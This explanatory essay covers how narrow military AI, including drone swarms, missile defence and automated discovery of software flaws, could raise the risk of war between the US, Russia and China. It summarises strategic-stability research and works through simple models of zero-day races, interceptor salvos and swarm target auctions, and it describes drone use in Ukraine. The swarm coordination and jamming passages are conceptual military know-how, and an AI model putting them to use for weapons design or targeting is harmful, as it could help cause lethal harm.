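# Drone swarms, missile defence and AI-enabled cyberattack: how narrow military AI could raise the risk of war between major powers

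## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Narrow military AI is software that does one limited kind of military task, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone's camera image, sorting radar tracks or finding flaws in an opponent's computer code. Since about 2017, some security writers have argued that military use of AI could make war between major powers more likely. The version of the argument about narrow AI does not require machines to become generally intelligent or governments to give computers a role in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The argument has three steps.

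1. AI does routine military work at a scale and speed that human staff cannot match.
2. At that scale and speed, routine work adds up to new capabilities, and some of these threaten what rival states rely on for their safety, above all their nuclear forces.
3. A state under such a threat has more reason to strike early in a crisis, or to build new weapons in peacetime, and war becomes likelier.

Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. A drone might be very good at recognising tanks but threaten nothing that Russian or Chinese leaders regard as vital. A government that does feel threatened might respond only by hiding its missiles better, which would not make war more likely.

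This argument mostly concerns AI in ordinary, non-nuclear forces, rather than the more familiar fear of a computer that launches nuclear missiles on its own. The main reason such AI matters to nuclear planners, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is that nuclear and non-nuclear forces often share equipment. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite could look like the opening move of a nuclear war. The American effort is also going into non-nuclear uses. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis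 and office work.

Two studies shaped much of the current argument. The first came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with long ties to the US military. In May and June 2017 it held three workshops on the period up to 2040, each with 15 to 19 nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that the participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage the nuclear balance, but disagreed about how and why. Some thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to matter much. Others thought that even a system that barely worked would frighten an opponent into acting rashly. A third group expected states to learn to fool each other's AI, which might reduce the danger or increase it.

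For the second study, SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) reviewed the AI plans of each of the eight declared nuclear-armed states and drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. They accepted that a rival's investment in AI, even outside its nuclear forces, could make a state fear for its own deterrent. But they found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and thought political tension and poor communication would play at least as large a part. The last step of the argument is therefore best read as a claim that AI makes an already bad crisis somewhat more likely to end in war.

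"Major powers" here means the United States, Russia and China, which Geist and Lohn give as examples of major nuclear powers. Six other states have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Limiting the claim to the first three makes it harder to defend, because Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly safe from attack in the near term, but think small ones may not. China is a less clear case, since they suggest it is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about whether its deterrent could survive America's advanced non-nuclear weapons.

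### Narrow AI

Boulanin and colleagues observe that once a computing technique becomes common, people stop calling it AI and start calling it software. A definition based on technique therefore goes out of date sooner than one based on task. Here, narrow AI means a system used for one bounded kind of task that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, whatever else the underlying model could do. Three cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

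The first example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Its radar detects incoming missiles, its computer identifies which of them threaten the ship, and in automatic mode it fires without a sailor choosing each target. Engineers wrote the original rules by hand, without machine learning. The Phalanx still counts as narrow AI, because telling a threat from a harmless radar track takes perception and judgement. Some readers will find this too broad, but it helps to clarify the argument. If a gun from 1980 is narrow AI, then the mere presence of AI in a weapon cannot be what endangers peace, and the argument has to rest on how much more the newer systems do.

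A drone that flies a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates does not count as narrow AI, because people made every choice about its target before take-off. This is true even if the drone is cheap, accurate, very destructive and arrives with three hundred others. If the same drone has a camera and software that picks out a fuel tank in the last kilometre, it counts as narrow AI for that kilometre. News reports tend to call both AI drones, but the difference matters a good deal for judging what AI has contributed to a war.

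The hardest case to classify is a general-purpose language model that a cyber unit uses only to find software flaws. It is narrow AI if judged by that task, but the same model could draft a speech or plan a supply convoy. This example would have seemed strange in 2018, when Lohn and Geist, in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, described the AI of the day as impressive but "specialized". In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues still wrote that narrow systems work reliably only on the tasks and in the settings they were built for. Much of what armed forces are buying no longer fits those descriptions. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts older models, which were trained for a single job, with models that learn broad patterns and are then adapted by users, including for military work. One of its examples is a group at Xi'an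 Technological University in China that used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

By 2026, "non-general" more often describes how a system is used than the system itself, so a rival learns less from seeing what a state owns. A rival who photographs a Phalanx knows roughly what it is for, but one who learns that a cyber command has licensed a language model still knows very little about what the staff do with it.

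### Deterrence and second-strike capability

Deterrence means threatening retaliation to dissuade an opponent from attacking a state or its allies. For nuclear powers, the threat depends on second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A counterforce attack endangers that capability because it targets the opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities.

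American strategists took some years to see how much depends on whether nuclear forces can survive an attack. Gerson's essay in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) describes the work of Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst who studied the air force's bomber bases in the early 1950s. The United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120. But in a war American bombers would move to crowded overseas bases within Soviet reach, and Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47s there. A force that vulnerable invites attack and also pushes its owner towards firing first. President Eisenhower did plan to get his bombers into the air at the first sign of a Soviet strike.

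The remedy was to make the weapons hard to destroy, for instance by putting them on submarines. Each side also benefits when the other does this. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the theory, recalls in his foreword to the volume that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building forces that America could not destroy. McNamara reasoned that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were about to be hit.

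### Strategic stability, and what changes when striking first pays

An example with invented numbers shows why McNamara was pleased. States A and B are in a crisis, and each must decide whether to wait or strike. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. Both keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, so if either strikes, the other retaliates in full and each loses 100 units. Let *p* be the probability, as A's leaders see it, that B is about to attack. If A waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. If A strikes, it loses 100 for certain, so waiting is better whenever *p* is below 1. B's leaders can make the same calculation, and A's leaders know it, so each side has little reason to expect an attack.

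Now suppose that new sensors let either side find and destroy most of the other's missiles by going first. The side that strikes first loses only 40, because little comes back. The side that waits and gets hit still loses 100. For A, waiting costs 100*p* as before, but striking now costs 40, so striking is the better choice as soon as *p* rises above 0.4. In general, if going first costs *F* and going second costs *S*, a state does better to strike once

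*p* > *F*/*S*.

Only *F* has changed in this example; neither side has become more aggressive or wants anything new. But *p* will then change too, because A knows that B faces the same threshold, and B knows that A knows this. Schelling, whom Gerson quotes, thought that the main motive for a surprise attack might be the fear of "being a poor second for not going first".

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for arms. It has two parts. Crisis stability concerns incentives to strike first once a crisis has begun, as in the example. Arms-race stability concerns incentives to build more or new weapons in peacetime, and it can fail long before any crisis. If B's leaders learn that A is working on the sensors, they can build more missiles, or keep the ones they have ready to fire at a few minutes' warning. Geist and Lohn see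 Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large warhead, as a response to American missile defences and to America's ability to target Russian forces.

The example leaves out a lot and, unlike most real rivalries, is symmetrical. If only A has the new sensors, B gains nothing by a large first strike, because A's missiles would survive it. James Acton, in his chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, thinks a frightened state in that position would more plausibly use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. He judged in 2013 that only Russia came close to being able to attempt a disarming strike on the United States. He also points out that analysts used to include silo hardness and missile accuracy in their models because these were easy to quantify, unlike panic, bad advice and misread signals.

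The definition above is one of several. Some people use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even generally peaceful relations. In the same book, C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray object more broadly that the narrow, weapons-centred idea belongs to the Cold War, and doubt that mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack could be relied on to prevent a naval clash between China and the United States over Taiwan. This is a valid objection to the argument about AI, because a war between major powers could begin with ships and aircraft while every nuclear missile on both sides stayed safe. Whether AI makes such a war more likely depends on other factors, such as the offence-defence balance (how effective a unit of investment in attack is against a unit of investment in defence) and the reasons why states fight.

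### Taking the AI out

Modern weapons combine many technologies. An attack by several hundred drones involves motors, batteries, radio links, explosives, factories and some software, and it is easy to credit the whole effect to the software. To judge how much the AI contributes, it helps to ask what would be lost if someone removed it and left everything else in place.

Removing AI would change nothing for drones on pre-programmed routes. Human analysts searching satellite images for missile trucks would still find some, but hours or days later, which may be too late for a target that moves. Experts would still find software flaws by hand, but fewer per month. In the last two cases, AI adds speed or quantity to a job that people already do, so the argument depends on whether it adds enough to put a rival's forces in danger.

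History gives some reason for caution about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Geist and Lohn note that better missile accuracy made land-based silos less safe long ago, which is why the three major powers put weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles, but the technology of the time was not good enough. Geist and Lohn concede that the challenge to stability is not unique to AI, but they think AI makes it more acute because it is progressing quickly and affects so many parts of nuclear strategy. They also show a limit to AI's help. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a missile truck is, the truck can drive away while the weapon is in the air.

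Rivals respond to what they think a system can do. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking missile launchers would be destabilising if others merely believed that it worked, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. AI could therefore make a weapon much more alarming while adding little to its performance. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as a precedent, saying that efforts to build it upset the arms balance even though the technology was not viable.

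## How larger numbers shift the balance between attack and defence

If AI's main contribution is to do existing military jobs in greater quantity, its effect on war depends partly on what happens when both sides do more. A state gains an advantage by building more drones than its rival or finding more flaws in its rival's software, but rivals tend to copy each other. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), by two researchers then at the University of Oxford, gives reasons to think that the balance between attack and defence often shifts even when both sides increase their efforts equally. In its simple models of conflict, equal growth helps the attacker at first. In some of them, further growth then helps the defender.

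### Putting attack and defence into a formula

Garfinkel and Dafoe make the idea of an offence-defence balance precise with a contest success function, a tool from economics that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and *S* measures how well the attack goes. E[*S*] is the expected value of *S*, meaning its average if the same contest took place many times. Whoever uses the formula chooses the units. Investment could be dollars, tank divisions or hours of programmers' time, and success could be land captured, missiles that hit, or a win.

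Some earlier definitions treated the balance between attack and defence as independent of how much the two sides spend. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote in 1995 that if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the attacker would need $6 million to beat a defender who spends $2 million. That assumption can fail, for example when a state builds a wall along its border. If the state can afford to wall off only half the border, an invader can go round the end. If it spends twice as much and closes the border, the wall becomes far more than twice as hard to beat. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940 because it did not extend along the Belgian border. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would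 have done better in the same war if both sides had had double the resources.

They track such changes with two measures. Ratio-for-success starts from a goal. It takes the level of success *s* that the attacker wants, finds the smallest investment that would achieve it, and divides the defender's investment by that amount:

*R*ₛ(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*}

A value of 2 means that the attacker can reach its goal by spending half as much as the defender, so higher values mean easier attacks. Success-from-a-ratio starts from the spending instead. If the defender invests *r* times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect this much success:

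*F*ᵣ(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

When *r* is 1, the two sides spend the same. If either measure rises as *D* grows, that growth favours attack, and if the measure falls, it favours defence.

### Software flaws

The clearest case is a race to find flaws in the defender's software. The attacker looks for zero-days, which are flaws the defender does not know about, and the defender tries to find and patch the same flaws first.

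Suppose that the software contains *N* flaws, that each side comes across them at random, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker then finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if its effort is greater than that. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it. The expected number of zero-days is therefore the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender missed:

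E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Zero-days the attacker holds | Attacker's effort needed to hold nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 18 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 | impossible |

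When both sides put in little effort, they find mostly different flaws, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. As both increase their effort, the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender has also found more of those same flaws. The number of zero-days peaks at an effort of 50 and falls to zero at 100. The ratio-for-success in the last column also rises and then falls. If the defender raises its effort from 10 to 50, the attacker must work harder to find nine zero-days, but it needs only 18 units of effort to the defender's 50. This raises the ratio from 1 to about 2.8. By an effort of 90, the ratio is back to 1.

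Counting zero-days makes sense for an attacker that wants a large stock of them, but the same model gives a very different result for an attacker that needs only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker holds a zero-day unless both missed the same flaw, so its chance is 99 per cent. Against that attacker, growth barely helps the defender until it finds the last flaw. Some operations need more than one zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four in Windows.

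### Gaps and saturation

The same rise and fall appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. In an example with the same proportions as theirs, an army could cross a border at ten places, each with room for at most ten brigades. The defender spreads its brigades evenly because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates as many as it can at a few crossings, and loses two brigades for every defending brigade it meets.

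With ten brigades on each side, the defender has one at each crossing. The attacker sends all ten to a single crossing, loses two and gets eight through. With 30 on each side, the attacker can fill three crossings and loses six brigades out of ten at each, so 12 get through. With 50 on each side, the defender has five brigades at every crossing, and the attacker loses every brigade it sends. A far more detailed 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that larger forces help the attacker when numbers are low and the defender when they are high.

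Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to four conditions. They treat any attack as a contest over many separate points, such as border crossings or software flaws, and each side covers these points to some degree.

- Local defence superiority: where the defender has covered a point fully, an attack on that point achieves roughly nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
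- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, there is likely to be at least one point where the attacker's coverage is well ahead of the defender's and an attack achieves something.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

When neither side has invested anything, there is no attack. As investment grows, gaps open and the attacker gets through some of them. Eventually the defender covers every point and has local superiority everywhere, so the attacker's success drops back towards zero. The four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern, but it could also arise in other ways.

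### Missiles against interceptors

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. In the case that Garfinkel and Dafoe consider, an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship, and the ship fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying the missile it aims at, and each missile that survives has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. A missile with *D*/*A* interceptors aimed at it escapes all of them with probability (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), so the expected number of hits is

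E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose that *P* is 0.7, *Q* is 0.5 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Each missile then has a 9 per cent chance of getting past both interceptors and a 4.5 per cent chance of hitting the ship. An attack with 10 missiles produces 0.45 expected hits and an attack with 100 produces 4.5, even though the ship fires 200 interceptors instead of 20. Growth favours the attacker at every scale because expected hits rise in proportion to the number of missiles.

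The larger attack is much more dangerous to a ship that one hit might cripple. If each missile succeeds or fails independently of the others, the ship has a 63 per cent chance of escaping untouched from 10 missiles and a 1 per cent chance from 100. To keep expected hits no higher than with 10 missiles, it would need about four interceptors for each of the 100 missiles, or about 400 in total. That is 20 times as many as it needed against 10 missiles.

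If the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, the number of hits would eventually fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another, and because a ship can carry only so many. The result also depends on having a single target. Each missile still has a 4.5 per cent chance of a hit, so if the numbers of ships and missiles both rose tenfold, no ship would be worse off.

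In a nuclear setting, the word "attack" can mislead, because the missiles trying to get through may be ones that a state fires in retaliation. A rule that favours those missiles would then protect second-strike capability, which makes both sides less tempted to strike first. Zachary Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that offence-defence theorists call nuclear weapons the ultimate defensive weapon for this reason, and that, on this view, any technology that weakens retaliation would favour the offence.

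### Swarm against swarm

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another without a pilot for each. An attack by a swarm resembles a missile attack in that many small craft head for a target and the defender tries to destroy them on the way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible when the defender relies mainly on a swarm of its own. Defending drones can hover, so they can hold a fixed region of air, and they can coordinate their movements closely. One drone might also deal with several attackers in turn.

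Much depends on whether a defending drone can destroy more than one attacker. A drone that rams its target destroys itself and leaves a gap for the next attacker, while one that shoots can stay in place until it runs out of ammunition. If the cheap and reliable defenders are the ones that ram, swarm defence will work more like the warship's interceptors, and larger numbers may continue to favour attack.

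Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers of drones will end up favouring the defender. They add that this would matter less if guns or area-denial weapons prove more important than defensive swarms. All of this was speculative in 2019, when the only military swarms they knew to be in development, such as the Pentagon's Perdix drones, had no munitions.

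Even if larger numbers eventually favour defence, they favour attackers until the defender is close to saturation, and that period could be destructive. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that tanks and aircraft may have temporarily made attack easier early in the Second World War. The commenter adds that a later return to balance is little comfort if deaths have risen sharply in the meantime.

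### Three ways technology changes the balance

Technology can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattack. It can also change how an existing form of conflict works, so that the same investments produce a different result. Machine guns and barbed wire did this before the First World War by making soldiers much better at holding ground. Or it can increase how much each side invests while the contest success function, which relates those investments to the outcome, stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought scholars had given this last effect too little attention, and that AI and robotics would make it harder to ignore.

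Their main reason is that copying software costs very little. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this to drones in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An army with 10,000 remotely piloted drones in the air needs 10,000 people to fly them, but with autonomy, one person could launch a swarm of 100. AI would remove the shortage of pilots, but factories, transport and maintenance would still limit the number of drones.

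*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the effects of changes in quantity should also be easier to forecast than those of new weapons. It contrasts the arrival of the dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, with the subsequent race between Britain and Germany to build more of them. A new weapon's effects are hard to foresee because it calls for new tactics, which armed forces learn partly by trial and error. Before 1914, for example, most analysts did not realise how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance towards defence.

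A growing number of drones can also change how a battle works, which a forecast based only on their number would miss. Scharre says that the many drones over Ukraine seem to have made the front more static. Neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them and preparing to meet it. In the border example, the attacker succeeded early only because the defender didn't know where the attack would fall. A defender who knew could put all ten of its brigades at the right crossing and stop all ten of the attacker's.

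### How well the assumptions hold

The formulas treat a conflict as a single round in which each side uses everything it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that the formulas cannot represent reinforcements or repeated salvos. They expect that adding rounds would usually leave the pattern unchanged, but had not explored this in depth. A simple check of the missile case supports their expectation. If the ship can see whether its first shot worked before it fires a second, it fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, then about three more at the missiles that survive. It gets the protection of 20 interceptors by using roughly 13, but expected hits are still 0.45 for 10 missiles and 4.5 for 100.

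Timing matters more in the software case. An attacker who finds a flaw in January can exploit it until the defender finds and patches it in March. The formula leaves out this two-month advantage because both sides know about the flaw by the end. It therefore understates what an attacker can do with a flaw that stays secret only briefly.

The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws, *N*, although programmers keep writing new code with new flaws in it. If *N* grows from 100 to 1,000 while each side's effort grows from 50 to 500, zero-days rise from 25 to 250. The defender still finds half the flaws and gets no closer to saturation, so growth favours attack as steadily as it does with missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defence gains the long-run advantage only if defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom they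 cite, has suggested that tools will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software.

Defenders must also patch the flaws they find. The model leaves out this step by assuming that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. If a defender finds all 100 flaws but leaves 20 unpatched, an attacker who also finds all 100 can still use 20 of them.

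The model assumes that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are uncorrelated, so a flaw the attacker finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the defender's search. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and a later RAND study supported him but did not settle the matter. Automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. In the extreme case, both sides run the same tool and it finds the same flaws in the same order. The attacker then holds only the flaws it finds after the defender has stopped looking. If the attacker's effort is 60 and the defender's is 50, the attacker holds 10 zero-days, where the original formula gives 30. If their efforts are equal, it holds none, however large those efforts are.

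Garfinkel and Dafoe also found in their own checks that correlation favours the defender. They conclude that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, because it would increase searching but might also increase the overlap between the flaws each side finds. They suggest measuring how often different tools find the same flaws. The overlap would probably be smaller if an attacker kept a better tool secret.

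The missile formula overstates the defender's success in at least two ways. It assumes that each interceptor has the same chance of success however crowded the sky is, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that saturation is possible because interceptors would obstruct each other. If crowding cut *P* from 0.7 to 0.6 in the larger battle, 100 missiles would produce 8 expected hits, up from 4.5. The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If two of them always missed together, for example because a radar was jammed, the second would add nothing, and 10 missiles would produce 1.5 expected hits, up from 0.45.

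The analysis so far assumes that both sides grow together. If only the attacker in the software race raises its effort from 10 to 50, it holds 45 zero-days, compared with five if only the defender does. Which side can afford to grow faster may therefore matter more than the shape of the curve. Kallenborn thinks cost may favour defence, because defensive autonomous weapons do not have to move and can work on ground their owner knows, which should make them cheaper and more numerous.

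### Whether there is a single balance to measure

Several writers reject the idea of a single offence-defence balance. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses three imaginary countries, one of plains, one of mountains and one with long coasts, to argue that no single balance covers all their conflicts. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) note in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Kallenborn gives the example of air defence, which cheap drones may overwhelm but AI can also improve. The threat from drones is already pushing armed forces to make such improvements.

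Whether attack or defence has the advantage can also depend on the level of war being considered. An article from NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that defence is becoming dominant at the tactical level, in individual battles. But as Kallenborn observes, a weapon that defends troops from incoming fire can be protecting an invasion force. An army that can easily defend each of its units might use that advantage to conquer a neighbour.

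Garfinkel and Dafoe largely agree with this objection. They prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, and each of their formulas covers one such case. The objection is a good reason to distrust general claims like "AI favours the offence", but it doesn't undermine a formula for missiles fired at a ship.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, accepts that a large, complex system gives attackers an edge in a random hunt for flaws, because defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. But she attributes most successful cyberattacks so far to the attackers' simpler goals and the defenders' poor management. A well-run organisation checks its software for common errors before release, scans for flaws continually and keeps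 its systems up to date. It also has full access to its own computers, which an attacker lacks. In the software model, good management reduces *N* and makes each unit of defensive effort more effective, so two states with the same budget could face very different odds.

Slayton considers what an attack is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Stealing data is fairly cheap, but sabotaging machinery takes detailed knowledge that engineers often pass on in person and never store on a computer. She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers had all the zero-days they needed, so counting zero-days would have greatly overstated what they could achieve.

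One reply is that skill can go into the formula if *A* and *D* measure capability instead of money, which Garfinkel and Dafoe allow. The mathematics still works but is harder to use, because an intelligence agency can estimate a rival's budget more easily than the skill of its staff. It is also unknown how many flaws a large system contains, and without *N* a government cannot tell whether more searching by both sides will help attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the direction of change at low and high levels of *A* and *D*, and leave open whether an advantage for attack makes war more likely. Scharre sees a similar difficulty with drones. States can count each other's aircraft and tanks, but he cannot think of a good way, short of fighting, to find out whose swarming software is better.

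## Drone swarms: how they work and what recent wars show

Fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf has begun to provide the evidence about drones that Garfinkel and Dafoe lacked in 2019. Most of it concerns cheap drones used in large numbers. Few of the attacks that news reports call swarms involved drones that coordinated with one another, so AI contributed less to them than the word "swarm" suggests.

### Four things that people call swarms

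The drones in a swarm adjust to each other's actions without each having its own pilot. People also use the word "swarm" for three simpler things. One way to tell them apart is by what happens after a defender shoots down one drone on its way to a target.

Most small attack drones at the front in Ukraine have one pilot each, so if a drone fails, the target survives until another pilot decides to attack it. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Straits Times.

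If the drones follow pre-programmed routes, no other drone takes over from one that is lost, because the rest carry on to their own coordinates. Planners can only compensate beforehand, by sending several drones at each target. Drone light shows are also pre-programmed, and TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that their fixed routes and central control would work badly against an enemy.

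A salvo can also have just enough coordination to keep all its weapons from hitting the same target. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has had this ability for more than 20 years. The first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones use a similar order, set by the colour of each drone's wings. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can jump the queue, and the drones behind it follow. The V2U is on the border of the definition of a swarm because each drone adjusts only a little to what its neighbours do.

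In a true swarm, when a drone is lost, the others divide its work among themselves. One person can launch a hundred pre-programmed drones that do not respond to each other. This reduces the number of pilots needed, but the drones are not a swarm. Robert Tollast, in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, thinks that "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm" does.

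### How the drones coordinate

The drones in a swarm have to avoid collisions, share what they see and decide which of them attacks what.

Drones in a swarm usually coordinate their movement using rules modelled on animals. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds would flock if each one followed three rules, which were to keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the group. Each drone needs to know only where its nearest neighbours are. If two drift too close, both turn away, and if one disappears, the others close the gap without an order. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, mentions a Hungarian design for 100 drones that fly this way with no central controller.

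Flocking keeps the drones together. To find targets, each drone runs recognition software on its camera images and sends the others a short message giving the type of object detected, its position, the time and a confidence score. This takes far less radio capacity than sending video. The receiving drones then have to work out whether two reports describe the same object. If two drones report trucks 15 metres apart, the software could mistake two trucks for one and let one escape, or mistake one truck for two and send two drones to attack it.

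Radio also limits the size of the group. If every drone reported directly to every other, eight drones would send 56 messages in each round and 100 drones would send 9,900. Drones can instead relay messages through their neighbours in a mesh network, but these networks are hard to enlarge. According to The Straits Times, this difficulty is the main reason some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away.

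The drones can then divide up the targets by auction, a common method in robotics. Each drone's bid for a target is the target's value multiplied by the drone's chance of destroying it. For example, if a drone has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a radar worth 10, it bids 9.

| | Radar (worth 10) | Launcher (worth 8) | Truck (worth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Drone 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
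| Drone 3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Each drone broadcasts its bids and applies the same rule, so the drones all reach the same answer without a leader. Drone 1 gets the radar because its bid of 9.0 is the highest in the table. Drone 3 gets the launcher because its bid of 4.8 is the highest of those that remain, which leaves the truck for drone 2. The expected value destroyed is 9.0 + 4.8 + 2.8 = 16.6. Assigning drone 2 to the radar, drone 1 to the launcher and drone 3 to the truck would have given 16.8. This kind of auction is quick but can fall slightly short of the best assignment.

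Now suppose a defender shoots down drone 1 halfway to the radar. The other two detect the loss when its regular signal stops, and they run the auction again. Drone 2 wins the radar with a bid of 8.0 and abandons the truck, while drone 3 keeps the launcher. The expected value is now 12.8. If the drones had kept their original assignments, it would have been 7.6, because none would have attacked the radar.

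Jamming can cause the same procedure to assign targets badly. If an enemy cuts drone 1's radio but the drone keeps flying, drone 2 will switch to the radar anyway. Two drones then attack the radar, the truck escapes, and the expected value falls from 16.6 to 14.6.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from giving each drone its own target, which doesn't require a swarm. Brimstone missiles could do this decades ago. Three drones that all chased the radar would destroy an expected value of 9.9, and giving them separate targets adds 6.7. Reassigning targets adds another 5.2, but only when a drone is lost. Against a weak defence that shoots down few drones, a true swarm might therefore do hardly any better than a well-planned salvo.

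The calculations for flocking and auctions are also old and need little computing power. Most of the recent progress has been in recognising objects with a computer small enough for a drone to carry. RUSI traces this to 2015, when a new method, You Only Look Once, more than doubled the speed of object recognition, and the chip company Nvidia released a small processor that could run such software on board. That same year, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, but with little computing on the drones.

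### What armed forces have used and tested

Ukraine has used small groups of coordinated drones in combat. The Cipher Brief cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. According to The Straits Times, in one mission in September 2025 a single operator used a scout drone to find the target, and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together.

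Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, is less autonomous. Its drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to hit. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told the paper that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. This is one soldier's impression, though it is more credible than the company's marketing because he isn't selling the system.

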